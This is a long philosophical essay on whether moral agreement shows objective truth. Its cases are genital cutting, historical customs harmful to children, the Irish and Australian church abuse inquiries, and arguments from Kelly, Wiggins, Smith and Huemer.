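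Deaths are a stronger argument for treating genital cutting as more urgent than hospital circumcision. In *Are 'Anti-FGM' Campaigns Harmful?*, the campaigner Hilary Burrage (2026) cites a 2023 University of Birmingham study that attributed 44,320 excess deaths a year to cutting. That figure is a statistical estimate, not a count of recorded deaths, and could be far too high. But even a tenth of that number would be a good reason to give cutting greater urgency.

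Severity therefore separates infibulation, and probably most Type 2 cutting, from the circumcision of a baby in a clinic, but it can't explain why the nick is forbidden and the circumcision is not. A campaigner could defend a total ban as easier to enforce, because families might use a legal nick as cover for something worse. This may be sensible policy, but it doesn't show that the nick itself is wrong.

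Female genital cutting, male circumcision and intersex surgery differ less in purpose than people expect. Parents give many of the same reasons for cutting sons and daughters, including religion, hygiene, looks and resemblance to other children. Surgeons who operate on intersex babies want the child's body to fit social expectations of a boy or a girl, and Ahmadu says the Kono think about initiation in a similar way.

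The WHO calls female genital cutting an extreme form of discrimination against women. Earp objects that nearly every society that cuts girls also cuts boys, and that most patriarchal societies cut only boys or neither sex. The anthropologist Lori Leonard found that adolescent girls among the Sara of Chad organised the cutting themselves. Their mothers, who had not been cut, mostly opposed it, and the community's religious leader fined girls who took part.

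The Sara are an exception to the claim that men or elders impose cutting on girls. But cutting both sexes doesn't make a custom equal. Burrage argues that girls who are cut are more likely to marry early and leave school soon afterwards. If a boy's initiation leads to authority and a girl's leads to an early marriage, the rites affect their lives differently, even if the operations are similar. This is a good argument about societies where that is true, though the UN agencies claimed in 2008 that it was true of every society that practises cutting. The argument adds an objection to cutting girls but doesn't remove the objections to cutting boys, who still haven't consented.

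### What follows from an inconsistency

Earp describes hypocrisy as condemning another group's practice in the name of a supposedly universal value while accepting a practice of one's own that violates that value. Nelson thinks this account is too hasty, because people can fail to notice what their own principles imply, and since morality is complicated, the failure may be blameless. Many Westerners picture a terrified child and permanent injury when they think of cutting, but not when they think of their sons' circumcisions. Nelson attributes at least part of their inconsistency to ignorance, but finds it harder to excuse in the UN and WHO, which have less reason to be ignorant.

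Nelson's distinction affects how much we should blame the critics of cutting, but not whether they are right about it, since a hypocrite can be right. Nussbaum's point about apartheid applies here. Americans who condemned apartheid while tolerating racism at home should have condemned that racism as well, not stopped condemning apartheid.

But inconsistency alone doesn't determine which judgement to give up. Someone who accepts the circumcision of boys and condemns the nick can become consistent by condemning both or accepting both. In 2016 two gynaecologists, Kavita Shah Arora and Allan Jacobs, proposed in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that the law should permit minimal procedures on girls. They and Earp start from a similar comparison and reach opposite conclusions, so each side needs a further argument about whether such procedures wrong a child.

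### The 2025 paper and its critics

*Harms of the current global anti-FGM campaign* (Ahmadu, Bader and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* three months before the dispute reached British newspapers in December 2025. Its 26 authors, who include Fuambai Ahmadu, Richard Shweder and Earp, disagree about cutting itself. Some oppose all genital cutting that is neither voluntary nor medically necessary, some would allow religious or customary cutting for boys only, and some would leave the decision to parents unless there is evidence of serious harm. They agree that the campaign unfairly singles out African and Asian customs of cutting girls, and that the campaign itself causes harm.

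Most of Ahmadu and colleagues' examples concern migrants in rich countries. Health workers in some countries have to ask women about cutting even when the women have come about something else, and some women stop seeking care as a result. Many governments count every daughter of migrants from practising countries as at risk, although research suggests that most migrants who expect to stay give up the custom. In Australia, two girls underwent six years of surveillance, including medical examinations, before an appeal court found no evidence of injury. Ahmadu and colleagues also argue that women's self-esteem can be damaged when they hear their bodies described as mutilated. They want writers to use the word only for individuals who describe their own bodies that way.

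All of this could be true even if cutting were wrong everywhere. A country can enforce a just law badly, and the remedy is then to enforce it better. But the paper discusses medical harm as well as the campaign. A boxed summary describes long-term medical complications as infrequent, and says that critics have challenged the WHO study of childbirth but doesn't explain their criticisms. Readers who suspected that the paper played down the harm had some reason to.

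The British philosopher Kathleen Stock (2025) argues that the paper's position is inconsistent. She says its authors who oppose some or all cutting of children should want to keep the word "mutilation" for the acts they condemn, and keep the laws against them. If fairness requires equal treatment, it could as easily require a ban on all such operations. This last point is her best, and it applies to anyone who infers from a double standard that we should object less.

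Stock's diagnosis, which blames cultural relativism, is less convincing. She says that if relativism were true, there would be no such thing as unfairness. But a relativist can call a law unfair relative to a society's standards, whereas an error theorist must deny that anything is unfair. The paper doesn't argue for relativism either. It calls the campaign's effects unjust, and some of its authors hold that all non-consensual cutting is wrong. Stock thinks that several conflicting virtues are genuine and that human flourishing limits what can count as good. By that standard she condemns the most drastic forms of cutting, but admits that matters are "not so clear" with minimal ones. Her view of the nick is therefore closer to that of some of the paper's authors than her tone suggests.

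Burrage, replying to the paper, holds that whether cutting can be justified is not open to debate. She objects that the paper gives little attention to deaths and dismisses patriarchy in a single remark. She also says that people do challenge the circumcision of boys and cosmetic surgery. She opposes cutting boys herself, so the charge of a double standard doesn't apply to her. AWRA Group's *Violence against girls is not a thought experiment* accepts that racial profiling and distrust of healthcare are real problems, which survivors have raised for decades, but complains that the debate often goes on without survivors. Ahmadu and colleagues make the same complaint on behalf of women who don't regard themselves as victims. Both complaints may be fair, because women who have undergone cutting disagree with one another.

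Defenders of the paper say that its critics have misread it. In The Elephant, Lotte Hughes and Ellen Gruenbaum (the latter one of the paper's authors) insist that it doesn't promote cutting and that its authors want policy to rest on accurate evidence. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Rethinking the Ethics and Politics of the Global Campaign*, which summarises a discussion with Earp, likewise says that the speakers accept that protecting children is legitimate and want an ethical framework without double standards.

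### How much a selective norm proves

If people condemned the cutting of girls because they recognised that nobody should remove healthy tissue from a child who can't consent, we would expect them to condemn the circumcision of boys too. Many Americans don't, and how familiar each practice is to them explains their judgments better than the principle does. The condemnation of cutting girls may still be right, but the international consensus is weaker evidence that governments have grasped a moral truth.

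However, applying a principle selectively doesn't show that it is false. Some of the Americans who declared in 1776 that all men are created equal owned slaves. Most people now think the declaration was right and the slaveholding was wrong.

The consensus may rest on a principle that parents must not do a child serious and lasting physical damage without an overwhelming reason. Someone who holds that principle can consistently condemn infibulation and accept hospital circumcision, if they think circumcision does little damage, but the principle gives them no basis for condemning a harmless nick. The convergence argument is therefore stronger if it relies on condemnation of the severe forms rather than the official condemnation of every type.

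The consent principle condemns the nick, and it treats girls, boys and intersex children alike. But it is much further from universal. Circumcising sons is a religious custom for most Jews and Muslims, and Ahmadu and colleagues point out that people in some communities see a person's body as belonging partly to the group and think the group may rightly make decisions about it. A critic of relativism who adopts the consent principle avoids the charge of double standards, but can no longer claim that nearly all societies accept the principle.

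## Institutionalised child abuse: approved customs and concealed crimes

Critics of relativism who want a less disputed example than genital cutting sometimes choose institutionalised child abuse. Abuse that a society approves of as a custom counts against the claim that everyone condemns harming children. But abuse that an institution forbids yet conceals seems to support the claim, because people rarely hide what everyone around them accepts.

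### Locke's list

The English philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), cited approved customs to show that nobody is born with moral knowledge. Whole nations, he wrote, had left infants in the fields to die of want or wild beasts. The Mingrelians, a Christian people of western Georgia, buried children alive "without scruple". Other peoples buried a baby with a mother who had died in childbirth, or killed a child whose stars an astrologer thought unlucky. Locke added that readers needn't look to remote countries for examples, since the Greeks and Romans had exposed their infants "without pity or remorse".

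Many of his contemporaries believed that God had printed moral rules on every human mind. Locke took the rule that seemed to him most likely to be innate, "Parents, preserve and cherish your children", and argued roughly as follows:

1. If the rule were innate, everyone would know it, and would know that God punishes those who break it.
2. A whole society could not calmly and publicly approve of breaking a rule that all its members knew in this way.
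3. Whole societies have calmly and publicly approved of abandoning or killing children.
4. So the rule is not innate.

Locke expected the objection that people often break rules they accept. He granted it where they don't disown the rule and still fear shame or punishment for breaking it. Only breaches that a society allows count as evidence for his third premise, so concealed crimes would not have supported it.

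He was not a relativist. He thought that moral rules were as true as the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, and that people have to work out both. Relativists therefore can't use his conclusion to support their view, but a critic of relativism who claims that all peoples have condemned harming children has to explain the cases he lists.

Parts of the list are poor evidence. Locke relied on travel books, and the third Earl of Shaftesbury mocked "the credulous Mr. Locke" for believing them. The claim that the Caribs fattened children to eat them is the kind of story colonists told about peoples they were fighting. The Greek and Roman example is much stronger because the people who followed the custom wrote about it themselves.

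### Four customs and their reasons

In 1 BC an Egyptian worker named Hilarion wrote from Alexandria to Alis, who was expecting a baby. He told her to keep the baby if it was a boy and cast it out if it was a girl. In the same letter he begged her to take care of the child they already had, and promised to send money as soon as he was paid. He evidently didn't see the two instructions as inconsistent.

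The historian William Harris, in *Child-Exposure in the Roman Empire* (1994), argued that exposure was widespread and that most people accepted it as unavoidable. Parents exposed infants because they were poor, because a child was illegitimate or deformed, or because they wanted no more heirs. Many of the infants survived, since strangers picked them up, often to raise as slaves, so parents could hope for something better than death. A Roman baby also received its name only after about a week, and until then its place in the family was uncertain. Parents may not have thought of exposure as harming one of their children, though they can hardly have thought it good for the infant. (Hume later imagined an Athenian father who pleaded that he did it out of love.)

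But Locke was wrong to call the custom "uncondemned". Jewish writers rejected it, and in the first century AD the Stoic philosopher Musonius Rufus attacked rich parents who exposed their younger children so that the older ones would inherit more. Rome prohibited exposure, probably in 374. The custom had been tolerated but criticised, much as genital cutting is in The Gambia.

In the Inca empire, officials chose children for a rite called *capacocha*, honoured them with ceremonies, and killed them at shrines, some on mountain summits. According to Spanish chroniclers, the Incas made such sacrifices when an emperor died or fell ill, or after a natural disaster, and believed that the children went to live among the gods. Families could benefit. In the early 1620s the priest Rodrigo Hernández Príncipe recorded a tradition about a girl named Tanta Carhua, whose father became a local lord in return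 for giving her up. She is supposed to have said that no further honour could equal the feasts held for her in Cuzco.

According to these beliefs, the child gained more than she lost. Parents may not all have agreed. The Jesuit Bernabé Cobo wrote that they had to hand over their children with signs of happiness and that showing sadness was a serious offence, which suggests that some parents grieved. Andrew Wilson and colleagues (2013) analysed the hair of three children found frozen on the volcano Llullaillaco. The eldest, a girl of about thirteen, had consumed far more coca and alcohol in her last year than before, and the researchers suggested that the drugs may have made her more compliant. The chroniclers were Catholics writing after the conquest, and few of them had reason to be fair. Their accounts are still better evidence of the empire's official teaching than of what parents thought.

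The American anthropologist Gilbert Herdt began fieldwork in the highlands of Papua New Guinea in 1974, among a people he called the Sambia. In *Guardians of the Flutes* (1981) he reported that Sambia men believed girls mature by themselves but boys do not, so men had to make boys grow. They took boys of about seven to ten from their mothers and put them through years of initiation. The rites included beatings, painful bloodletting and sexual contact with older youths, which modern child-protection law would treat as abuse. The men intended the rites to hurt and frighten the boys, because they were raising warriors in a region of constant raiding. They believed that leaving a boy uninitiated would do the real harm, because he would stay small and weak. The Sambia gave up the rites in the late twentieth century, after warfare had ended and missions, schools and paid work had changed their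 lives.

The fourth custom was only partly approved. From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, Italian families had boys castrated before puberty to preserve their high voices. Most churches barred women from their choirs, and opera houses later paid the best castrati enormous fees. The historian John Rosselli (1988) compared the decision to placing a child in a monastery. A poor family gave up a son's chance of marriage in return for a secure career, in a society where celibacy was common and respectable. A few castrati became rich, but many more spent their lives in church choirs. Everyone involved knew that the operation was permanent and that the boy would never have children.

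Civil and Church law forbade castration, but popes employed castrati in their own choir. Benedict XIV, pope from 1740 to 1758, held that the operation was unlawful but advised bishops against expelling the singers. When the English music historian Charles Burney travelled through Italy in 1770, he asked where the castrations took place. People in Milan told him Venice, people in Venice told him Bologna, and so on down to Naples. He concluded that "all the Italians are so much ashamed of it" that each province blamed another.

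Critics of relativism can explain the Inca and Sambia customs more easily than the rest of this evidence, because those customs depended on false beliefs about gods and about how boys grow. If a boy really would waste away without a painful treatment, most modern parents would agree to it. So the customs don't establish a basic moral disagreement, although other factors may also have sustained them.

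False beliefs explain much less about exposure and castration. Hilarion's letter contains no theory about the gods, and he must have had a fair idea of what happened to abandoned girls. Poverty explains why some parents abandoned their children, but not why the rich parents whom Musonius criticised did. The families of castrati understood the operation's effects about as well as we do. In both cases, adults knowingly gave up a child's life or body, partly for other people's benefit. Their conduct is hard to reconcile with a universal rule that children's basic interests come first, whether or not we can blame them for it.

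### Two inquiries

Ireland's Commission to Inquire into Child Abuse, under Justice Seán Ryan, published its findings in 2009. It dealt mainly with industrial schools and reformatories, where courts sent children to live. Catholic religious orders ran these institutions, and the Department of Education was responsible for inspecting them. The commission heard in private from 1,090 witnesses, who described abuse in 216 schools, homes, hospitals and foster placements and identified more than 800 abusers, according to The Irish Times' *Physical, emotional and sexual abuse was widespread in State institutions*. More than 90 per cent of them reported physical abuse and more than 500 people reported sexual abuse, mostly between 1930 and 1990.

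Industrial Memories' *Conclusions*, a University College Dublin copy of the commission's main findings, describes sexual abuse as endemic in boys' institutions but not systemic in girls' schools. When the orders learned of sexual abuse, they usually moved the offender to another post, where he often abused again. Other offenders left the order with a dispensation from their vows, which spared them the disgrace of dismissal, and some were teaching elsewhere within days.

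Australia held a larger inquiry, the Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse. Its *Final Report* (2017) concluded that tens of thousands of children had suffered sexual abuse in Australian institutions, and that the true number would never be known. People had reported abuse in more than 4,000 institutions. The commission held 57 public hearings and 8,013 private sessions and made 409 recommendations, according to its closing announcement, *Final Report released*.

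The commission had analysed 6,875 survivors' accounts by May 2017. About 59 per cent of these survivors described abuse in institutions run by religious organisations, and 32 per cent in institutions run by governments. These survivors chose to come forward, so the proportions can't show how common abuse was in each kind of institution. Recent cases are also under-represented, because survivors took 24 years on average to tell anyone. The evidence on prevalence is somewhat better for the Catholic Church. The commission's volume *Religious institutions* estimates that 7 per cent of priests who served between 1950 and 2010 were alleged perpetrators, after adjusting for how long each man served. Among the Christian Brothers, a teaching order, the figure was 22 per cent.

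Church leaders in both countries put the institution's reputation before the safety of children. The Australian commissioners also found "remarkable similarities" in how religious bodies with different beliefs and structures, from Anglicans to Jehovah's Witnesses, responded to abuse. These bodies handled complaints internally, treated the accused leniently and rarely went to the police.

### What concealment proves

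A critic of relativism could see these cover-ups as unusually strong evidence. The orders hid the abuse, so they must have known it was wrong, and if even the wrongdoers accepted the prohibition, hardly anyone rejects it.

Locke's discussion gives this inference some support. He thought that when people break a rule but fear shame, censure or punishment, their fear shows that the rule has some hold on them. But he also observed that people sometimes profess rules they don't privately believe, to protect their reputation among those who do. People also hide things they think are right. Catholic families in Elizabethan England hid priests, and Sambia men, who considered their initiation rites essential, threatened to kill boys who revealed them to women. Hiding something shows that people expect others to object, or want to keep others from knowing, but it doesn't show that they think it is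 wrong themselves.

The cover-ups are therefore good evidence about the surrounding society. Bishops and heads of orders evidently believed that parents, police and parishioners would be appalled, and they knew those people well. In the part of its conclusions that Industrial Memories reproduces, the same commission found that none of the schools observed the regulations limiting corporal punishment, and that the Department of Education knew it. Staff beat boys in front of other children, and sometimes beat runaways publicly. The commissioners inferred "a cultural understanding within the system that beating boys was acceptable and appropriate". The Irish Times' *Sexual abuse report* (2024) points out that the Irish State explicitly approved corporal punishment until 1982. The schools were much more open about beatings than about sexual abuse, as one would expect if secrecy followed public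 opinion. The beatings were therefore an approved custom and the sexual abuse a concealed crime, and a critic who cites both as one case of "abuse" will get the evidence wrong.

It is harder to establish whether the orders themselves accepted the prohibition. One test is how they acted when they had little to fear from exposure. In the 1940s, boys at one Irish school could speak in confidence at a sodality, a Catholic devotional society. They named several Brothers as abusers, who were gone soon afterwards. At another school, a single Brother campaigned to uncover sexual activity and identified several abusers. The men who acted against abusers seem to have thought that abuse was wrong whether or not the public heard of it. But the sodality stopped meeting, as one would expect if the order mostly wanted silence.

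The religious orders generally reported lay abusers to the police but dealt with their own members privately. The Ryan commission saw this as a sign that they understood how serious the offence was. That is a reasonable inference, but an order that cared only about avoiding scandal could have behaved in the same way, because reporting a hired workman does an order little harm and may even protect its reputation.

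Fear of scandal alone could explain some of the evidence. The Ryan commission found that when the orders considered the risk that a man would offend again, they considered the bad publicity but not the danger to children. The Dublin Archdiocese bought insurance against claims in 1987, by which time three archbishops had between them received information about complaints against at least 17 priests. A separate investigation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2009), called the purchase proof that the archdiocese knew of abuse "as a potential major cost". Knowing about a potential cost is not evidence that the archdiocese thought the abuse was wrong.

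When the orders discovered abuse in their boys' schools, they sometimes punished the boy as severely as his abuser, and some of those in charge saw the child as corrupted. Neither acceptance nor fear fully explains this treatment. It makes more sense if they thought the wrong was the sexual act itself, in which both had taken part, than if they thought it was the harm done to the boy.

Church teaching makes this reading more plausible. The Dublin Archdiocese Commission of Investigation notes that Church law described sexual interference with a minor as the "worst crime". This is weaker evidence of a firm prohibition on harming children than it sounds, because the Vatican's 1962 instruction on such cases applied the phrase first to a cleric's sexual acts with another male and put acts with children on the same level. Wilkinson and Cahill, in a paper for New Zealand's inquiry into abuse in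 care, argue that Christianity has always condemned child sexual abuse but in recent centuries treated it as a sin and not a crime. The Church rarely used its own penalties, and its leaders did not think abuse was a matter for the police.

The Australian commissioners found it "almost incomprehensible" that religious leaders could have regarded abuse as a moral failure that contrition and penance would correct. The leaders' view is easier to understand if they thought of abuse mainly as a breach of chastity. An offender could repent of that in private and start again in another parish, and the leaders could overlook the harm to the child.

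The Irish orders made a related defence, that society at the time had not understood sexual abuse and had seen it as a moral failing in a Brother or priest. The Ryan commission answered that the abuse was a criminal offence, and that the orders' own documents showed they knew abusers tended to reoffend. This refutes the claim that the orders didn't know the acts were forbidden or likely to recur, but it doesn't show that they understood, or cared about, what the acts did to children.

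The orders probably did condemn the acts, sincerely in many cases, but under a different rule from the one critics of relativism have in mind. The boys' parents condemned the acts as an injury to their sons, while many of the men in charge condemned them as a sin against purity. If we counted only whether people condemned the acts, we would find complete agreement. The difference appears only in how people responded, because superiors arranged transfers when parents would have called the police.

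### The Convention and its limits

The closest thing to a modern consensus on the treatment of children is the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), which had no equivalent in Locke's time. Its 196 parties include every member of the United Nations except the United States, which signed it in 1995 but has never ratified it. Article 19 requires governments to protect every child from all forms of physical and mental violence, including violence by parents. Article 24 requires them to work towards abolishing traditional practices that damage children's health.

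Ratifying the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is weak evidence of how a party behaves. The Holy See, the governing body of the Catholic Church, ratified it in 1990, earlier than most states. But according to the Royal Commission, the main protocol of the Catholic Church in Australia did not require Church leaders to report abuse allegations to the police until 2010.

Many governments also attached conditions when they joined. The *Convention on the Rights of the Child* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists reservations or declarations from countries as different as Afghanistan, Canada, China and France. Other parties formally objected to some of these, including those made by Bangladesh, Botswana and Brunei. The length of the list exaggerates the disagreement about harm, because many entries concern other matters. Argentina, for instance, declared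 that childhood begins at conception. Others are directly relevant, such as Singapore's declaration that the treaty does not prohibit "the judicious application of corporal punishment in the best interest of the child".

Singapore's position is closer to normal practice than the treaty is. The UN committee that monitors the Convention reads it as forbidding all physical punishment. Yet UN News' *It's time to end physical punishment of kids once and for all* (2025) reported in August 2025 that only 67 countries, about a third of the parties, had banned it completely, at home and at school. England and Northern Ireland still allow parents a defence of "reasonable punishment", as The Week's *The countries where smacking children is illegal* notes. Nearly every country, however, has a law against what it counts as child abuse.

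An estimated 1.2 billion children are physically punished at home each year, according to WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026), which describes evidence that this harms their health and behaviour, and no positive outcomes. The Center for Global Development reports that parents and teachers in many places still regard it as an effective or necessary way to educate a child, and according to UN News this belief persists even where the practice is illegal. Much of the dispute is therefore about facts, but it might persist even if everyone accepted the medical evidence, because some parents also think that a disobedient child deserves punishment, whatever its effects.

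Child marriage shows a similar gap between principle and practice. Some 640 million women and girls alive today married before they were 18, according to Global Issues' *5 common myths about child marriage* (2025). Many countries forbid it in principle but set the minimum age below 18, or make exceptions for parental consent or for religious or customary law. The Convention leaves some room for this, because it defines a child as anyone under 18 unless national law grants majority earlier (FCDO, 1992).

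The exceptions aren't confined to poor or traditional societies. Until 2018 every American state allowed people under 18 to marry. By August 2025 only 16 states had a minimum age of 18 with no exceptions, according to *Legal gaps and enduring harm* (2025), a report by the women's rights organisation Equality Now. California, Mississippi, New Mexico and Oklahoma set no absolute minimum. More than 314,000 children, some as young as 10, married legally in the United States between 2000 and 2021, according to Equality Now's *New report highlights legal loopholes that permit child marriage* (2025).

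These laws don't prove that most Californians approve of marrying off ten-year-olds. A legislature may keep an old exception because nobody has thought about it, or because it wants to let two seventeen-year-olds with a baby marry. Far more people surely condemn the marriage of a ten-year-old than that of two seventeen-year-olds. But if critics of relativism can discount lax laws as evidence of what people believe, relativists can also discount strict ones, including the treaty that 196 parties have joined.

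### Which prohibition survives

The table tests three possible universal rules against the practices. "Yes" means that people who accepted the rule could also have defended the practice, given what they believed about its effects.

| Practice | Never seriously harm a child | Harm a child only for its own good | Never harm a child merely for an adult's pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of infants | No | Rarely | Yes |
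| Inca sacrifice | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Sambia initiation | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Castration of singers | No | Perhaps | Mostly |
| Sexual abuse in schools and churches | No | No | No |

The first rule is too broad to be universal, unless "harm" excludes anything that people think is justified by its benefits. The second is more promising, and most defenders of genital cutting and smacking claim to follow it. But the exposure of infants counts against its being universal. When a Roman couple abandoned a healthy baby so that their other children would inherit more, they sacrificed one child's interests to those of others, and many of their neighbours accepted this.

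The third rule fares best. It goes a little further than a ban on harming children for no benefit, because it also excludes the abuser's pleasure as a justification. The entry for castration is "mostly" because opera audiences paid for their own enjoyment, though families and churches justified the operation by the boy's livelihood and the worship of God. Perhaps the Italians Burney met were ashamed partly because they could see that applause was a poor reason to castrate a boy.

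Even this rule has seldom protected every child. Roman law punished men who seduced freeborn boys and girls, but it gave slave children no such protection from their owners, and some of these children had been abandoned as babies. Locke noticed the same pattern in the few rules he thought societies could not do without. Societies commonly neglected these rules in dealing with other societies, and he cited soldiers sacking a town as an example.

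The prohibition with the best claim to be universal is therefore the one against adults seriously harming the children of their own community merely for their own pleasure. The Convention protects every child within a government's jurisdiction and rejects many of the excuses that Romans, Incas and Sambia would have given. Nearly all governments support this broader prohibition, but the agreement is only a few decades old, and many still allow parents to hit their children or marry them off.

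## From agreement to objective truth

Suppose nearly every society condemns adults who seriously harm the children of their own community merely for pleasure. To conclude that such harm is objectively wrong, a critic of relativism has to explain this agreement and show that the explanation is better than its rivals. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. A detective makes one when she infers from a broken window and muddy footprints that a burglar came in from the garden.

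The static version of the convergence argument starts from agreement that already exists:

1. Nearly all societies condemn the practice.
2. The best explanation is that the practice is objectively wrong and people can recognise that it is.
3. So the practice is probably objectively wrong.

The historical version of the argument starts from growing agreement. Romans tolerated the exposure of infants, while modern states treat it as a crime. If many societies came to condemn a practice they once tolerated, perhaps they discovered something about it, as people discovered that the earth is round.

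Line 2 contains two claims, that there are moral truths and that people have some way of recognising them. The argument needs both, because a moral truth that nobody could detect wouldn't explain anybody's beliefs.

### An example with invented numbers

There are at least three possible explanations of why societies hold the moral views they do. *Cultural invention* means that societies make up their rules without constraint. *Shared sentiment* means that the rules reflect emotions and dispositions common to human beings, which do not require objective moral truth. *Moral perception* means that there are objective moral truths and people can recognise them.

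Suppose someone starts by giving cultural invention a probability of 50 per cent and each of the other two explanations 25 per cent. She then learns that nearly all societies condemn a practice. The third column of the table shows how likely she thinks such agreement would be under each explanation.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of agreement | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural invention | 50% | 1% | 1% |
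| Shared sentiment | 25% | 80% | 47% |
| Moral perception | 25% | 90% | 52% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two figures before it, divided by the sum of all three products (0.005 + 0.2 + 0.225 = 0.43). This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

The agreement all but eliminates cultural invention. A realist could truthfully say that it also doubles the probability of moral perception, but it nearly doubles the probability of shared sentiment too. These two hypotheses started out equally probable, and the odds are now only 9 to 8 in favour of moral perception. Someone who started with 2 per cent for cultural invention and 49 per cent for each of the others would end with only 53 per cent for moral perception.

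With other figures, shared sentiment could be the most probable explanation. Whatever the figures, evidence does little to separate two explanations that both make it likely. The argument is weaker still if societies took the rule from one another, which is Galton's problem again. If borrowing raised the chance of agreement under cultural invention from 1 to 40 per cent, the final probability of cultural invention would be 32 per cent, the same as shared sentiment and slightly below moral perception at 36.

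### God by common consent

Philosophers once used the same kind of argument to support belief in God. Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium* ("the agreement of peoples"), traces it to Plato's *Laws* and lists Cicero, Seneca and Calvin among those who endorsed some version of it. Some writers also applied it to ethics. According to the encyclopedia article *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God*, the English theologian Richard Hooker appealed to general agreement to justify his view that certain moral principles are immediately evident.

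Most philosophers now ignore the argument or treat it as a fallacy. Loren Meierding, however, used Bayes' theorem, with two hypotheses and then with four, to argue that it is a valid inductive argument. Kelly is more cautious, and thinks that widespread belief can be evidence but asks when it is.

If you think the recycling lorry comes tomorrow but see all your neighbours' bins on the kerb today, you should change your mind. They have probably seen a schedule that you haven't, so their belief stands in for evidence you lack. Other people's beliefs can also help when you already have the same evidence. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought a competent thinker should give others' beliefs little weight, because they are only "second-hand evidence". Kelly answers that anyone can misjudge evidence. If several people do the same long calculation and get your answer, you have more reason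 to trust it.

In another of Kelly's examples, he frames a butler for a crime so skilfully that everyone else reasonably believes the butler did it. Their agreement gives Kelly no reason to think the butler guilty, because he knows it rests on evidence he planted. He also imagines a world where evolution has made everyone believe in God for reasons unrelated to whether the belief is true. Their agreement would be little evidence that God exists. But Kelly thinks universal belief would be impressive evidence if it had no such undermining explanation, because it couldn't be the product of anyone's peculiar history or way of reasoning.

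Moral agreement can provide evidence in both of the ways Kelly describes. A Gambian midwife who opposes genital cutting may have seen difficult births that most people haven't, so her opposition is evidence about what cutting does. It is less clear that she has special evidence about whether those effects make cutting wrong. On that question, her view is more like a second opinion on a calculation. A moral conviction that people everywhere share could still be a quirk of the species, even though it isn't a personal one. Kelly admits that a whole group can make the same mistake in a calculation, and that each member would then reasonably become more confident of a wrong answer.

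An atheist who argues from moral agreement to moral truth faces a difficulty, because belief in gods is also very widespread. If the atheist explains that belief by human psychology, an anti-realist can ask why psychology shouldn't explain moral agreement as well.

### Wiggins and Smith

Realists have tried to say what kind of agreement would be evidence of truth. In 1987, the English philosopher David Wiggins suggested that "if X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). The convergence argument depends on the reverse inference, from agreement to truth, which does not follow because agreement can have other causes.

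Wiggins therefore cared about why people converge. People who can count agree that seven and five make twelve. The best explanation of their agreement includes a demonstration of the sum, after which there is nothing else to think. He thought that someone who went through the considerations about slavery would likewise find nothing else to think but that it is unjust.

The prohibition on hurting a child merely for pleasure passes this test easily, since hardly anyone can name a consideration in favour of doing so. The prohibition on female genital cutting does less well. Fuambai Ahmadu knows the considerations against the practice and still disagrees with them, so a critic would have to show what she has overlooked. Even a rule that passes might do so only because creatures with our feelings can't think otherwise. Wiggins could accept this, because he defended a "sensible subjectivism", on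 which values depend partly on human responses. A realist who wants mind-independent truths would need a further argument.

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith put more weight on history in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He pointed out that people once disagreed bitterly about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, and that moral argument helped to settle these disputes. He inferred that argument could settle many present disputes too, if everyone were rational and well informed. He thought the best explanation of this tendency is that people are converging on moral truths, which are far from obvious but which they can know by reasoning. Patrick Hassan quotes and criticises this argument in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019).

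Smith's version has an advantage over a simple count of societies because it specifies how people reach the truth. But he credited argument "inter alia" (among other things) with removing old disagreements, and his critics have focused on what those other things were.

### Huemer and the spread of liberal values

The American philosopher Michael Huemer gave the fullest version of the historical argument in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He argues that societies across the world have been moving towards liberalism, which he defines as an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. By this definition, most conservatives in modern democracies are liberals.

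Huemer's evidence covers a wide range of practices:

- In small-scale societies, people killed by other people account for an estimated 10 to 30 per cent of all deaths, far more than in twentieth-century Europe and the United States.
- Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.
- Courts once tortured suspects as a matter of routine, and most countries have abolished the practice over the past four centuries.
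- Slavery was legal in many societies throughout history and is now illegal in every country.
- By modern standards there were no democracies in 1800, and about half of all countries are democracies now.
- Women gained the vote, American segregation laws ended and the British and French empires broke up, mostly within the last hundred years or so.

Some of these figures describe conduct rather than belief, and murder can become rarer because the police improve. Huemer's case rests on the claim that values changed too, which he supports by citing the biblical rules on how severely a master may beat a slave and earlier writers who praised war. The evidence shows a large change, but it is selective. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Jeroen Hopster (2019) accepts much of it but thinks the trend looks smoother than it was, partly because of which examples people choose and partly because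 they look from a Western perspective. He also notes that some countries had clearly become less committed to liberal values in the previous decade.

Huemer argues that the usual rivals to realism can't explain the change. Biological evolution is too slow. If liberal values had always helped people to reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they never helped, evolution would explain only the illiberal values of the past, which a liberal realist would be happy to see discredited. The remaining possibility is that liberal values have recently begun to help people reproduce, but nobody thinks that segregation ended in the 1960s because racists were having fewer children.

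Huemer argues against the idea that the same genes might make people illiberal when life is hard and liberal when it is secure. The aristocrats of the past were secure, yet they oppressed everyone else. Evolution also hasn't had time to prepare people for rich societies, which hardly existed before the last few centuries.

Huemer accepts that people learn their values from their culture, but asks why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, but he doubts that it also happened to make torture less useful, war less glorious and votes for women more attractive. These changes all fit one coherent moral outlook, and he thinks it would be too great a coincidence if each had a separate cause.

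His own explanation is that most people's values come mainly from their genes and culture, but a few people at any time are slightly less biased than the rest. They notice some of their society's errors, though seldom all of them. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism. Such reformers tend to be articulate and influential, so they persuade others, and the next generation starts from a better position.

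Huemer grants that moral truths don't push anyone around. They explain events in another way:

1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people were likely to recognise its injustice eventually.
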